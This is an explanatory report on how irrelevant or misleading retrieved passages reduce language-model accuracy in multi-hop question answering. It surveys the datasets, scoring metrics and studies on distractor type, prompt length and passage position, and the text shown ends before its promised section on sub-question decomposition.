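# How distractor passages cause errors in open-book question answering, and whether sub-question decomposition reduces them

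## What are open-book question answering and distractor passages?

Open-book question answering is the task of answering a question from texts provided with it. For a language model, the texts are passages, usually a paragraph each, included in the prompt, which is the input from which the model generates its reply. In closed-book question answering, the prompt contains only the question, and the model has to rely on the knowledge stored in its parameters during training. *DRAGIN* (2024), a paper on when a model should stop writing and search, gives an example in which a model was asked how many people can sit in the home arena of the Lewiston Maineiacs, a junior ice hockey team in Maine. Without a passage, the model named the right arena but said it had 4,250 seats. With a Wikipedia passage about the arena in the prompt, it correctly answered 3,677.

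A distractor is a supplied passage that does not help answer the question. Distractors can cause a model to answer incorrectly even when the prompt also contains the necessary passage. One proposed remedy is sub-question decomposition, which splits the question into simpler ones that the model answers first.

### From search to answer

In practice, the passages usually come from a search. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches a collection for passages and gives them to a language model to answer from. It first scores each passage in the collection against the question and keeps the k best, where the designer sets k. BM25, an older scoring rule, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. Embedding search uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector, then scores a passage by the cosine of the angle between its vector and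 the question's. *CONRAG* (Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues, 2026) uses embedding search. A second model, the reranker, may then improve the order of the candidates, since a closer comparison is practical once only a few are left.

Next the system assembles the prompt. In *DRAGIN*, the prompt contains several worked examples, three numbered passages, an instruction to follow the format of the examples, and the question. The model then generates text, and a small program extracts the answer, which in *DRAGIN* is the words after "So the answer is". Newer systems repeat the cycle. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that choose at each step whether to search again, split the question or answer it. Each search returns five passages.

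A system supplies several passages because its ranking is unreliable. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering*, measured how many of the needed passages rank near the top on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each come with two needed passages and eight others. BM25 had 52% of the needed passages in its top two and 73% in its top five. The reranker that Jain and Garimella trained reached 88% and 98%. Even with the better ranker, supplying five passages instead of two therefore gains ten points, but at least three of the five are distractors. In general, if a question needs g passages and the system supplies k, at least k − g of them are distractors, however good the ranking.

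*DRAGIN* also gives an example of such a prompt. For a question about the fight song of the university whose main campus is in Lawrence, Kansas, the search returned one passage on the University of Kansas, one on the largest private employer in the Kansas City area and one on the area's population. The model, LLaMA-7B, failed. The paper attributes the failure to the longer prompt, but it reports no run with the relevant passage alone, so it is unclear whether the two distractors were the cause.

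### The arena question

This report's running example is a question from HotpotQA: what is the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games? Four passages matter in this example.

| Passage | Content | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Lewiston Maineiacs | The team played its home games at the Androscoggin Bank Colisée. | Gold |
| Androscoggin Bank Colisée | The arena, in Lewiston, Maine, has a capacity of 4,000, with 3,677 seated. | Gold |
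| First invented passage | The Maineiacs played their playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena. | Distractor |
| Second invented passage | The Maple Leaf Arena holds 4,500 spectators. | Distractor |

A gold passage contains information needed for the correct answer. A clean context is a prompt with the gold passages and no others, here the first two rows. A clean context can still be difficult, since the second gold passage contains a wrong number (4,000) next to the right one. *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy* (2023) shows a run in which the search found exactly these two passages and the model wrote down both numbers before answering 3,677.

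A multi-hop question needs facts from two or more passages. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) points out that "hop" counts passages, not steps of inference. The arena question has two hops, and the Androscoggin Bank Colisée is its bridge entity, the unnamed person, place or thing that links one fact to the next. The term "bridge entity" goes back to *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), whose example asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born; the bridge entity is Thom Yorke. Bridge entities make search hard because the question doesn't name them. The arena question names the team but not the arena, so its words lead easily to the first gold passage and much less easily to the second. In the *DRAGIN* case, the search succeeded because the model had already written the arena's name from memory and the system copied it into the query.

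Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) used GPT-4 to write the two invented passages for *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, which tests whether models follow misleading evidence. Together the passages form a false chain, a set of distractors that lead through a wrong bridge entity (the Maple Leaf Arena) to a wrong answer (4,500). They do not contradict the gold passages. The question asks about home games and the invented passages are about playoff games, so rejecting the wrong answer depends on that one-word difference.

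### Three Wikipedia datasets

Much of the evidence on distractors in multi-hop questions rests on three collections, and they differ in how hard their distractors are.

For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, the first of which links to the second, and asked for a question that needs both. Other questions by the workers compare two things from the same list, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more basketball teams. These are multi-hop but have no bridge entity. The dataset has 112,779 questions. For each one, the team added eight distractors to the two gold paragraphs and shuffled the ten. The distractors are the Wikipedia paragraphs that best match the question by tf-idf, which scores shared wording and gives more weight to rare terms. Here it was applied to pairs of adjacent words. The distractors resemble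 the question, but the procedure does not ensure that they suggest a competing answer.

This can let models take shortcuts. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a HotpotQA question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Only one person in the supplied paragraphs is best known for a satirical novel, so a model can find the answer without working out who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. In a sample of 100 questions, Yang and colleagues themselves judged that 6% needed only one paragraph and 2% were unanswerable.

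2WikiMultihopQA has 192,606 questions, all generated from templates. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) started from Wikidata, a database of facts in the form subject, property, object. For example, two facts state that the 7th Earl of Exeter's father was the 6th Earl and that the 6th Earl's father was the 5th. A rule turns "father of the father" into "paternal grandfather", and a template turns that into a question. For questions with a bridge entity, the program checked that the first article's summary mentions the bridge entity but does not contain the answer. Most questions come with two gold paragraphs and eight distractors, but questions that require finding two bridge entities and then comparing them come with four gold paragraphs and six distractors. To choose the distractors, Ho and colleagues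 took the 50 paragraphs most similar to the question and selected from them based on the type of thing the gold paragraphs describe, which removes one easy way of spotting a distractor.

MuSiQue is smaller, at 24,814 questions, and harder by design. Trivedi and colleagues built its questions by combining single-hop ones. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", and longer chains reach four hops. The team kept a pair only if trained models mostly failed on the second question when the bridge entity (here, Sam Nujoma) was blanked out. This filter is meant to stop models from skipping to the last step. If a model must answer every step and gets each one right independently with probability p, it answers a k-hop question correctly with probability at most p^k, which is 0.66 for p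 = 0.9 and four hops. If it can skip to the last step, its chance of success does not shrink as k grows, and its score is weak evidence of multi-hop reasoning.

Each MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs, of which two to four are gold. The distractors are retrieved from a pool of paragraphs that are gold for other single-hop questions, using the question's own sub-questions, with the intermediate answers removed, as the search query. For the arena question, the query would be about the seating capacity of an unnamed arena and would tend to retrieve the capacities of other arenas. Researchers still use the dataset. For example, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) evaluates on all 2,417 answerable questions in the MuSiQue development set. Trivedi and colleagues also used 2021 models to filter out many questions that could be answered without any passage. Current models have memorised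 far more of Wikipedia, so a correct answer is now probably weaker evidence that the model used the passages.

### Fixed passages or a search

All three datasets can be used in either the distractor setting or the retrieval setting. In the distractor setting, every question comes with a fixed set of passages that always includes the gold ones, so a wrong answer cannot be due to failed retrieval. In the retrieval setting, the system has to find the passages itself. Yang and colleagues searched the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million, and the hit rate for gold paragraphs in the top ten results was only 56%. A common compromise is to pool the passages from all questions and search that pool. The pools used by Bänziger and colleagues hold about 26,300 documents for MuSiQue and 56,700 for 2WikiMultihopQA.

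Errors in the retrieval setting have mixed causes. Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026), in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, pooled the passages of 500 questions from each dataset and checked whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved text. It did for 77% to 91% of questions, yet Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model, answered only 35% to 78% correctly. Distractors may not account for all of the difference, because the retrieved text can contain the answer but lack the passage with the bridge entity, and the model might have failed on some of these questions even without distractors.

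### Scoring answers and measuring the drop

Two scores dominate, both from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading-comprehension dataset. Exact match is 1 if the model's answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Before either comparison a program normalises both texts; in the version that *BOS Summary* (2026) spells out, it converts them to lowercase and strips punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Precision P is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the model's answer, recall R is the same number divided by the length of the reference, and

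$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the reference is "3,677" and the model answers "3,677 people". They share one word, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/3, while exact match is 0. F1 can also give partial credit to a wrong answer. If the reference were "3,677 seated", the answer "4,500 seated" would score 0.5.

A model's score can differ considerably depending on the metric. On the same 500 HotpotQA questions, Zarrinkia and colleagues report 56.6% exact match, 67.9% F1 and 78.0% accuracy for Llama-3.3-70B, where accuracy also accepts answers that differ only in wording, such as "NYC" for "New York City". People reached only 77.0% exact match on SQuAD, mostly because they included or left out inessential words.

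The distractor drop is a model's accuracy with a clean context minus its accuracy on the same questions, measured by the same metric, after distractors are added. In an early example from 2018, a small baseline network that Yang and colleagues trained on HotpotQA scored 63.6 F1 with only the gold paragraphs and 58.3 with the eight distractors mixed in, a drop of 5.3 points. It scored 34.4 when it had to rely on search, but that further loss is not part of the distractor drop because gold paragraphs were often missing.

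A method can be more accurate than another when distractors are present without being more resistant to them. Suppose one method scores 80 with a clean context and 70 with distractors, while another scores 88 and 78. The second is the better choice for answering questions among distractors, but it is no more resistant to them, since both methods lose ten points. If a study reports only the 70 and the 78, readers can't tell whether the second method resists distractors better or is just more accurate overall.

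### Random, related and misleading distractors

A random distractor is unrelated to the question, as a paragraph about the Seattle rock band Mother Love Bone would be to the arena question. A related distractor shares the question's topic but doesn't contain the answer, like an account of the 2006–07 league season, in which the Maineiacs finished first. A misleading distractor suggests a wrong answer, as the passage on the Maple Leaf Arena and its 4,500 spectators does.

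Misleading passages can come from real documents. The Maine Nordiques, a professional team of the 1970s, played in the same Lewiston building when it had an earlier name, and one description of the team says the hall had 2,800 seats. A search for hockey arenas in Lewiston could return that description. Whether a passage is a distractor also depends on the question, and the same description would be a gold passage for a question about the Nordiques.

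A hard negative is a distractor that a retriever ranks highly or that someone wrote to look relevant. It may be related or misleading, but it is seldom random. The distractors in all three datasets are hard negatives because a similarity search picked them. Researchers who want to test how random text affects a model have to add it separately.

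## Which passages mislead a model, and by how much?

Two distractors can rank equally high in a search and still differ greatly in the harm they do. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a score for comparing them. They show the model a question with a single irrelevant passage and tell it to answer from that passage only, or to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect of a passage p for a question q is the probability that the model does not abstain:

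$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

The passage is irrelevant, so abstaining is always correct. A score near 0 means that the model almost certainly abstains, and a score near 1 means that it almost certainly answers. The score takes little compute because the model processes the prompt only once, and a program then reads the probability of the first token (word piece) of "NO-RESPONSE".

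One question in the study is when the anime series One Piece first aired on Cartoon Network. The answer is April 2005. A search also returned a passage about a later dubbed version, which the channel began showing on September 29, 2007. That passage scored 1.0 on all seven models. When Llama-3.2-3B was given both this passage and the gold passage, it answered with the 2007 date.

The score measures how readily a model treats a passage as containing an answer, but a passage that had no influence can also score high if the model ignores the instruction and answers from memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question, since a tendency to answer from memory should affect all of them about equally. Falcon-3-3B often failed to abstain whatever the passage, and most of its scores are close to 1.

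The score also rates each passage on its own. In the arena question, the invented passage about the Maple Leaf Arena gives a capacity but no link to the Lewiston Maineiacs. A model that sees only this passage may well abstain, so the passage would get a low score. It misleads the model when combined with the other invented passage, which says that the team played there. For multi-hop questions, the score can therefore miss distractors that together form a false chain.

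### Better search leaves worse distractors

Amiraz and colleagues scored how distracting passages were for 4,700 questions, most of them single-hop, on open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They first removed every passage that contained or implied the right answer. The remaining passages ranked in much the same order across models, and the researchers conclude that the distracting effect is largely a property of the passage. The effect of a single passage can still differ widely between models. One model-written passage, which denies the belief that a Willie Nelson song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, had a distracting effect of 0.97 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B.

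Irrelevant passages near the top of the retrieval ranking had the highest distraction scores, and the average score fell steadily further down. Reranking the top 20 passages made the irrelevant ones in roughly the first five positions even more distracting. A likely reason is that the features that give a passage a high rank, such as the right name next to the right kind of date, also make it look like it contains the answer.

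Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, had already found the same pattern across search methods. They gave three models one gold passage and a growing number of irrelevant passages from E5 (a strong embedding search), Contriever (a weaker one), BM25 or random sampling. The better the search method was at finding gold passages, the more its irrelevant passages lowered accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of the three, stayed accurate with random passages but not with hard negatives.

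In a second test, Jin and colleagues let the search supply all the passages. With E5, accuracy rose at first and then levelled off or fell sharply as they retrieved more. With BM25, it mostly kept rising or dipped slightly. This test is weaker evidence about the distractors, because BM25 misses more gold passages when the list is short and so has more to gain from a longer one. The first test avoids this problem by keeping the gold passage fixed.

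Neither study shows that better search is bad overall. Jain and Garimella found on HotpotQA that a good reranker moves gold passages up and leaves fewer distractors in a short list. However, the remaining distractors are more misleading, so counting them underestimates the risk. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) reports that models can still answer incorrectly when a reranker has put the relevant passages first.

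### The drop with a gold passage present

A passage that scores high when shown alone won't necessarily mislead a model that can also see the right answer. Amiraz and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, by placing either a hard distractor (score above 0.8) or a weak one (score below 0.2) next to the gold passage. They averaged the results over both passage orders to cancel out the effect of order.

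Llama-3.3-70B answered 81.1% of questions correctly with the gold passage alone, 80.1% with a weak distractor added and 75.2% with a hard one, so its distractor drop was 1.0 point for the weak distractor and 5.9 for the hard one. Across the seven models, accuracy fell by 5.9 to 11.5 points with a hard distractor and by 0.5 to 5.4 with a weak one. All three 3-billion-parameter models lost more than 11 points with a hard distractor. The score thus predicts loss of accuracy, although the models still answered most questions correctly with a hard distractor.

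Amiraz and colleagues then fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. In one version, the passages came from ordinary search. In another, they were the most distracting passages a program could find or generate, and only half of the questions came with a relevant passage. On WebQuestions, which neither version used for training, Llama-3.2-3B reached 49.7% after training on the most distracting passages, against 42.1% after training on ordinary search results and 41.9% without fine-tuning.

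Most of the gain came on questions for which the prompt contained no relevant passage. The same model's score rose from 21.4% to 35.0% on those questions, but only from 54.4% to 58.7% when a relevant passage was present. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, training on hard distractors was slightly worse than training on reranked search results on Natural Questions when a relevant passage was present (59.8% against 63.2%). The training mainly taught the models to fall back on memory when every passage was useless. That is useful in a search system, but it is a different skill from picking the gold passage out of a mixed set. The comparison also didn't test the models on context without distractors, so we can't tell from it whether training reduced the drop in score that distractors cause.

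### NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, January 2026) presents NoisyBench, the largest recent comparison of distractor types. The benchmark has 2,766 questions from eleven datasets on question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each question appears in four versions: without distractors, with 100 random documents, with 20 unrelated chat histories, and with hard negatives.

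For the three question-answering datasets, MuSiQue among them, Lee and colleagues used the distractors already in the datasets as hard negatives. For the other datasets, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote long texts that resemble the question but do not help to solve it. A model then checked whether each text changed the question and whether it contained or implied the right answer. Discarding the texts that failed either check removed 2.7% of the examples.

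On MuSiQue, the scores in percent were:

| Model | No distractors | Random documents | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 |

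Hard negatives did more damage than random documents to every model, but the difference varied widely between models. Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 2.3 points to random documents and 49.9 to hard negatives. DeepSeek-R1-0528 lost 11.0 and 12.8, so the type of distractor hardly mattered for this model. Accuracy without distractors predicts the drop poorly, since the most accurate model without distractors lost far more than gpt-oss-120b.

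The exact sizes may be unreliable. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b were also the only models without a large drop on MultihopRAG, another of the question-answering datasets. Lee and colleagues ran only these two models through an outside provider, Together AI, so a difference in set-up may explain part of the gap. The untrained Qwen3-30B scores 22.2 on MuSiQue with hard negatives in the main results but 46.5 in the later training experiment. For most of the scores, a question also counts as correct if any of several sampled answers is right (eight, unless the dataset has its own number), so these scores are not comparable with the usual accuracy of a single answer.

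The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and compares harmonic means over the eleven datasets. Very low scores pull a harmonic mean down sharply, and this model scored only 0.8 on one tool-use task with hard negatives. With ordinary averages of the same scores, the drop is about 45%.

The written distractors (hard negatives) did not always lower scores more than random documents did. On BBEH-Mini, a set of logic problems, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 70.2 to 66.3 with random documents and to 35.2 with hard negatives. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it fell from 87.7 to 81.3 with random documents but only to 83.2 with hard negatives. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it fell from 94.0 to 90.0 with random documents and to 60.5 with hard negatives. The paper's text attributes the fall to 60.5 to random distractors, but its table lists it under hard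 negatives.

### Agents, longer reasoning and training

Lee and colleagues also tested the models in an agent workflow with tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The agents did better than the bare models when there were no distractors, but worse when there were. Lee and colleagues suggest that the agents rely too heavily on tool outputs and carry early mistakes into later steps. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

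More reasoning did not help with hard negatives either. In one test, the models answered each question five times, and the shorter answers were compared with the longer ones. Longer answers were more accurate on MuSiQue without distractors, but less accurate on every tested dataset when hard negatives were added. The models wrote more when the distractor was more similar to the question, but not when it was longer. This does not prove that long reasoning causes the errors, because the models may have written more on questions they were already likely to get wrong.

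A smaller experiment measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier part of the prompt. Qwen3-4B gave more attention to distracting text when its answer was wrong than when it was right. The test used arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence added, so it is weak evidence about how models choose between passages.

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), a form of reinforcement learning. Ordinary outcome training rewards the model for a correct final answer, and RARE adds a reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning, which a second model compares with a reference. This is meant to distinguish answers based on the right source from lucky guesses and answers recalled from memory.

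Averaged over all eleven datasets with hard negatives, Qwen3-4B scored 24.6 without training, 31.5 with outcome rewards and 33.4 with RARE added. Multi-hop questions benefited less clearly. On MuSiQue with hard negatives, RARE scored below outcome rewards alone for two of the three models:

| Model | Untrained | Prompting only | Outcome rewards | Outcome rewards and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.5 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 20.5 |
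| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.1 | 13.1 | 34.3 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5 | 52.5 | 50.3 | 51.9 |

For the largest model, a prompt with instructions for searching the supplied text worked as well as either kind of training. Models trained with RARE also improved when tested without distractors, so part of the gain is higher accuracy in general, and it is unclear how much of the accuracy drop caused by distractors the training removed.

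### Does random text help or hurt?

Lee and colleagues found that random documents lower accuracy, but an influential earlier paper, *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024), reported the opposite. It tested four models with at most 7 billion parameters on Natural Questions. Related distractors lowered accuracy, as expected. With the gold passage next to the question, adding a single related distractor reduced Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 42.8%. *NanoKnow* (2026) later repeated this part of the set-up on nanochat, a small open model, and also found that accuracy fell as more related distractors were added.

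Random passages, by contrast, could raise accuracy. Adding one lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 48.6%, but adding 14 brought it to 58.6%, slightly above its score with the gold passage alone. Another model, MPT, improved from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages. The best-known result comes from a more realistic test, in which a search supplied four passages that might not include a gold one. Adding 15 random passages raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a relative gain of 35%. Adding Reddit posts or strings of random words also helped.

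Random passages did not always help, even in that paper. Falcon lost accuracy when they were added to the gold passage. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 31.1% when four random passages stood between the gold passage and the question. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that the extra text might help by keeping the model's attention from concentrating too narrowly, but they did not offer a full explanation.

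Their set-up was also unusually restrictive. The prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no passage contained the answer, and the program cut off every reply after 15 tokens. It passed the instruction and passages to chat models as plain text, without the template that marks a user's message. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original results, then relaxed these settings. Their revised version used the chat template, allowed replies of up to 100 tokens, and dropped the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" option. The table gives accuracy in percent when the gold passage is next to the question.

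| Model | Original prompt, gold only | Original prompt, 14 random passages | Revised prompt, gold only | Revised prompt, 14 random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

The original prompt makes Llama 3's 53-point accuracy gain from random passages misleading. With the gold passage alone, 73.6% of the model's replies contained placeholder text, such as a blank line to fill in, and nearly all of those counted as wrong. Adding random passages made this formatting failure less common. Under the revised prompt, all five models did slightly worse with random passages, by 0.2 to 2.6 points. The same was true under a softer prompt, except that Qwen 2.5 gained about two points.

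The original models also ran at reduced numerical precision. Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that this did not cause the gain from random passages, though their figures support that more clearly for MPT than for Llama 2. At higher precision, MPT still gained from random passages, while Llama 2's accuracy fell from 60.9% without random passages to 53.6% with 14 of them. They tested the revised prompt only with the gold passage next to the question. The 35% gain came from the test with search results, and none of these studies repeated that test with the revised prompt.

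Most of the dispute is therefore about the baseline. If the prompt makes a model fail even with a clean context, random text can change the format of its replies and raise its score. With a reasonable prompt, a few random passages lower the score only slightly. The larger losses in NoisyBench, such as 11 points for DeepSeek-R1-0528, come from 100 documents and from questions that need several gold passages. It is unclear which of these differences matters most, since the studies also differ in their models and scoring.

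### Written distractors, real search results and newer models

Distractors written by a model may not resemble the passages a search returns. NoisyBench prompts a model to write long text that adds "plausible confusion", but search engines are not designed to select passages that confuse. Bhuiya and colleagues' invented passages about the Maple Leaf Arena were likewise written to support one particular wrong answer.

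Passages written by a model are not always more distracting than retrieved ones. Amiraz and colleagues compared retrieved passages with four kinds written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet: those that discussed a related topic, described a hypothetical case, denied a wrong answer, or presented a wrong answer as uncertain. On average, the top irrelevant passage from search with reranking was among the most distracting, and written passages on a related topic were the least. But for about 48% of questions, some other method produced a more distracting passage than search with reranking did. Written distractors thus cover cases that search misses, so they are useful for stress tests, but they don't show how often a real system retrieves such a passage.

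MuSiQue's distractors fall in between. They are real Wikipedia paragraphs, but they were found by searching a restricted pool with hidden sub-questions, and a user's search engine has neither. The drops on MuSiQue in NoisyBench therefore measure the effect of real text that was deliberately chosen to be hard.

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, used ordinary search and newer models. They took 270 questions about long documents such as papers, financial reports and manuals, and searched the web and an academic database for similar documents that do not contain the answer. A model and then a person checked the results. As random distractors they used the documents found for other questions, which matched the hard negatives closely in length and type. Accuracy in percent was:

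| Model | Gold document only | Four random documents | Four hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Hard negatives lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 5.6 points and Grok 4.3's by 6.2, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's by only 0.7. Gemini did slightly worse with random documents, but the 1.5-point difference amounts to only four questions. The difference between hard and random distractors is statistically significant only for GPT-5 mini, and only when results for two and four documents are combined. Each figure comes from a single run.

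These drops are far smaller than the worst ones in NoisyBench. Better models, more realistic distractors and differences in the task are all possible reasons. Each question in MUDDLE has one gold document, and a financial report from the wrong company is often easy to recognise. In MuSiQue, a model has to connect two to four short paragraphs, and one wrong link can make the answer wrong.

Tests outside question answering also find large differences between models. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to logic puzzles that need four steps. Qwen3.5-9B solved every puzzle with 128 extra rules, while the older DeepSeek-R1-14B's accuracy fell to 65% with 64 extra rules. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, found no close relation between reasoning ability and resistance to noise. Both results agree with the MuSiQue scores above, where Gemini-2.5-Pro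 scored well without distractors but lost accuracy when they were added.

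## Does the harm come from the number of passages, their length or their order?

Most of the drops in the previous section come from comparing a clean context with a prompt that also contains distractors. These two prompts differ in several ways at once. When eight distractors join the two gold passages for the arena question, the model has about five times as much text to read, in ten documents instead of two. Some of the new passages may give the capacities of other arenas, and the gold passages may end up third and eighth in the list. Any of these changes could lower accuracy. To measure one of them, an experiment has to hold the others fixed:

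| What changes | How to test it alone |
|---|---|
| Length of the prompt | Add text without adding documents or rival answers |
| Number of documents | Divide the same amount of text among more documents |
| Rival answers | Replace some distractors with others of the same length |
| Position of the gold passages | Reorder the same passages |

The second and third are the hardest to separate, because an extra document usually brings its own names, dates and numbers with it.

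### Fewer documents at the same length

In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the prompt length fixed. They started with the full set of paragraphs for each MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA question, then removed distractors at random, in steps, until only the gold paragraphs were left. At each step they lengthened the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from the same Wikipedia pages to restore the original token count. They also kept the gold information at about the same place in the prompt. If length were the only problem, scores should have stayed the same.

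Most models did better with fewer documents, with F1 rising by 5% to 10% on MuSiQue and by 10% to 20% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-27B both improved, and the smaller models in their families improved less. The exception was Qwen2.5, which scored about the same however many documents it received. Without any passages, no model scored above 0.08, so answers from memory explain little of the result. Oddly, GPT-4o did much worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Levy and colleagues suggest overfitting, but they tried only one prompt, so its wording may also be responsible.

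The experiment shows that length does not fully explain the harm, but it is weaker evidence that the number of documents matters in itself. Suppose the researchers remove a passage about the Maple Leaf Arena and lengthen the one about the Androscoggin Bank Colisée to keep the prompt the same length. The prompt now has one fewer document, but it also has one fewer seating capacity that the model could mistake for the answer, and the added text is about the right arena. A model that was sensitive only to competing answers would also improve. To rule this out, the researchers would have to split the same distracting text into different numbers of documents, which they did not do.

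### Longer prompts without more rivals

Length lowers accuracy even when the extra text contains no competing answer. *Context Rot* (2025), a report by Chroma, which makes search software for AI systems, tested 18 models by planting one sentence in a long text and asking about it. The question and the planted sentence stayed the same while the irrelevant text grew. Accuracy fell as the text got longer, and it fell faster when the planted sentence was less similar to the question.

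Chroma then added distractors. In one test, the planted sentence gave the best writing tip from a college classmate, which was to write every week, and a distractor gave a tip from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer texts. A distractor that does little harm in a short prompt may therefore do more in a long one, so the effects of length and distractors can't simply be added together.

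Even the sentence order of irrelevant text can affect accuracy. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays and papers than when it left them intact. Chroma offers no firm explanation, but the result means that two prompts of the same length can differ in difficulty even if neither contains a rival answer.

These tests use much longer inputs than most multi-hop experiments. Twenty Wikipedia paragraphs come to a few thousand tokens, while Chroma tested models across their full input windows, which for some models hold hundreds of thousands of tokens. At the short end of that range, the models did well even when the planted sentence was worded quite differently from the question. Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain a large drop on HotpotQA or MuSiQue, at least for models as strong as these.

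MUDDLE's random distractors are about as long as its hard negatives, so the effects of length and topical similarity can be compared directly. With GPT-5 mini, adding four random documents roughly tripled the median text length, from 116,000 characters to 362,000, but lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. Adding two did not lower it. On the same questions, Luo and colleagues found that accuracy was 3.0 points lower with two hard negatives than with two random documents, and the gap was 4.1 points with four of each.

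The prompts with hard negatives had 11% more text than those with random documents when there were two distractors, and 6% more when there were four. Luo and colleagues say they cannot fully rule out this difference in length as a cause. It probably explains little, though, since tripling the text with random documents had such a small effect. The bigger limitation is that the other models do not consistently show the pattern. With two added documents, Grok 4.3 scored slightly higher when they were hard negatives (73.3%) than when they were random (72.6%).

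MUDDLE is also multimodal. Its sources are PDFs, which it can supply as extracted text, page images or the original files. Luo and colleagues ran the distractor tests only on extracted text, because several long documents together exceed the providers' limits for images and PDFs. The results may not carry over to models that read the pages as images.

Even one short distractor can lower performance on multi-hop questions. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) gave a model all the gold passages for MuSiQue questions and then added a single distractor. Performance fell by more than 26% on two-hop questions, 13.5% on three-hop and 14.4% on four-hop. One added paragraph makes a prompt only slightly longer, so length is a poor explanation for losses this large.

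The 26% figure may be too high as a general estimate. In another test in the same paper, the model received either only the gold passages or five passages that included all of them. Exact match was 56.4% with only the gold passages and 48.1% with five passages, a relative loss of about 15%, even though the two-hop questions had three distractors each. The system uses Flan-T5-XL, a small model from 2022, to generate answers, and stronger models may lose less.

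### Evidence in the middle

The best-known result on order comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Liu, Lin and colleagues. They gave each model 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, each with one passage that contained the answer and 9, 19 or 29 distractors. The distractors were the highest-ranked Wikipedia passages that did not contain the answer. They then moved the answer passage to different places in the list without changing anything else.

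Models were most accurate when the gold passage came first or last and least accurate when it was in the middle. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the difference between the best and worst positions could exceed 20 points. That model answered 88.3% of questions correctly with the gold passage alone and 56.1% with no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the gold one in the worst position, it scored lower than with no passages, so the distractor drop was more than 32 points.

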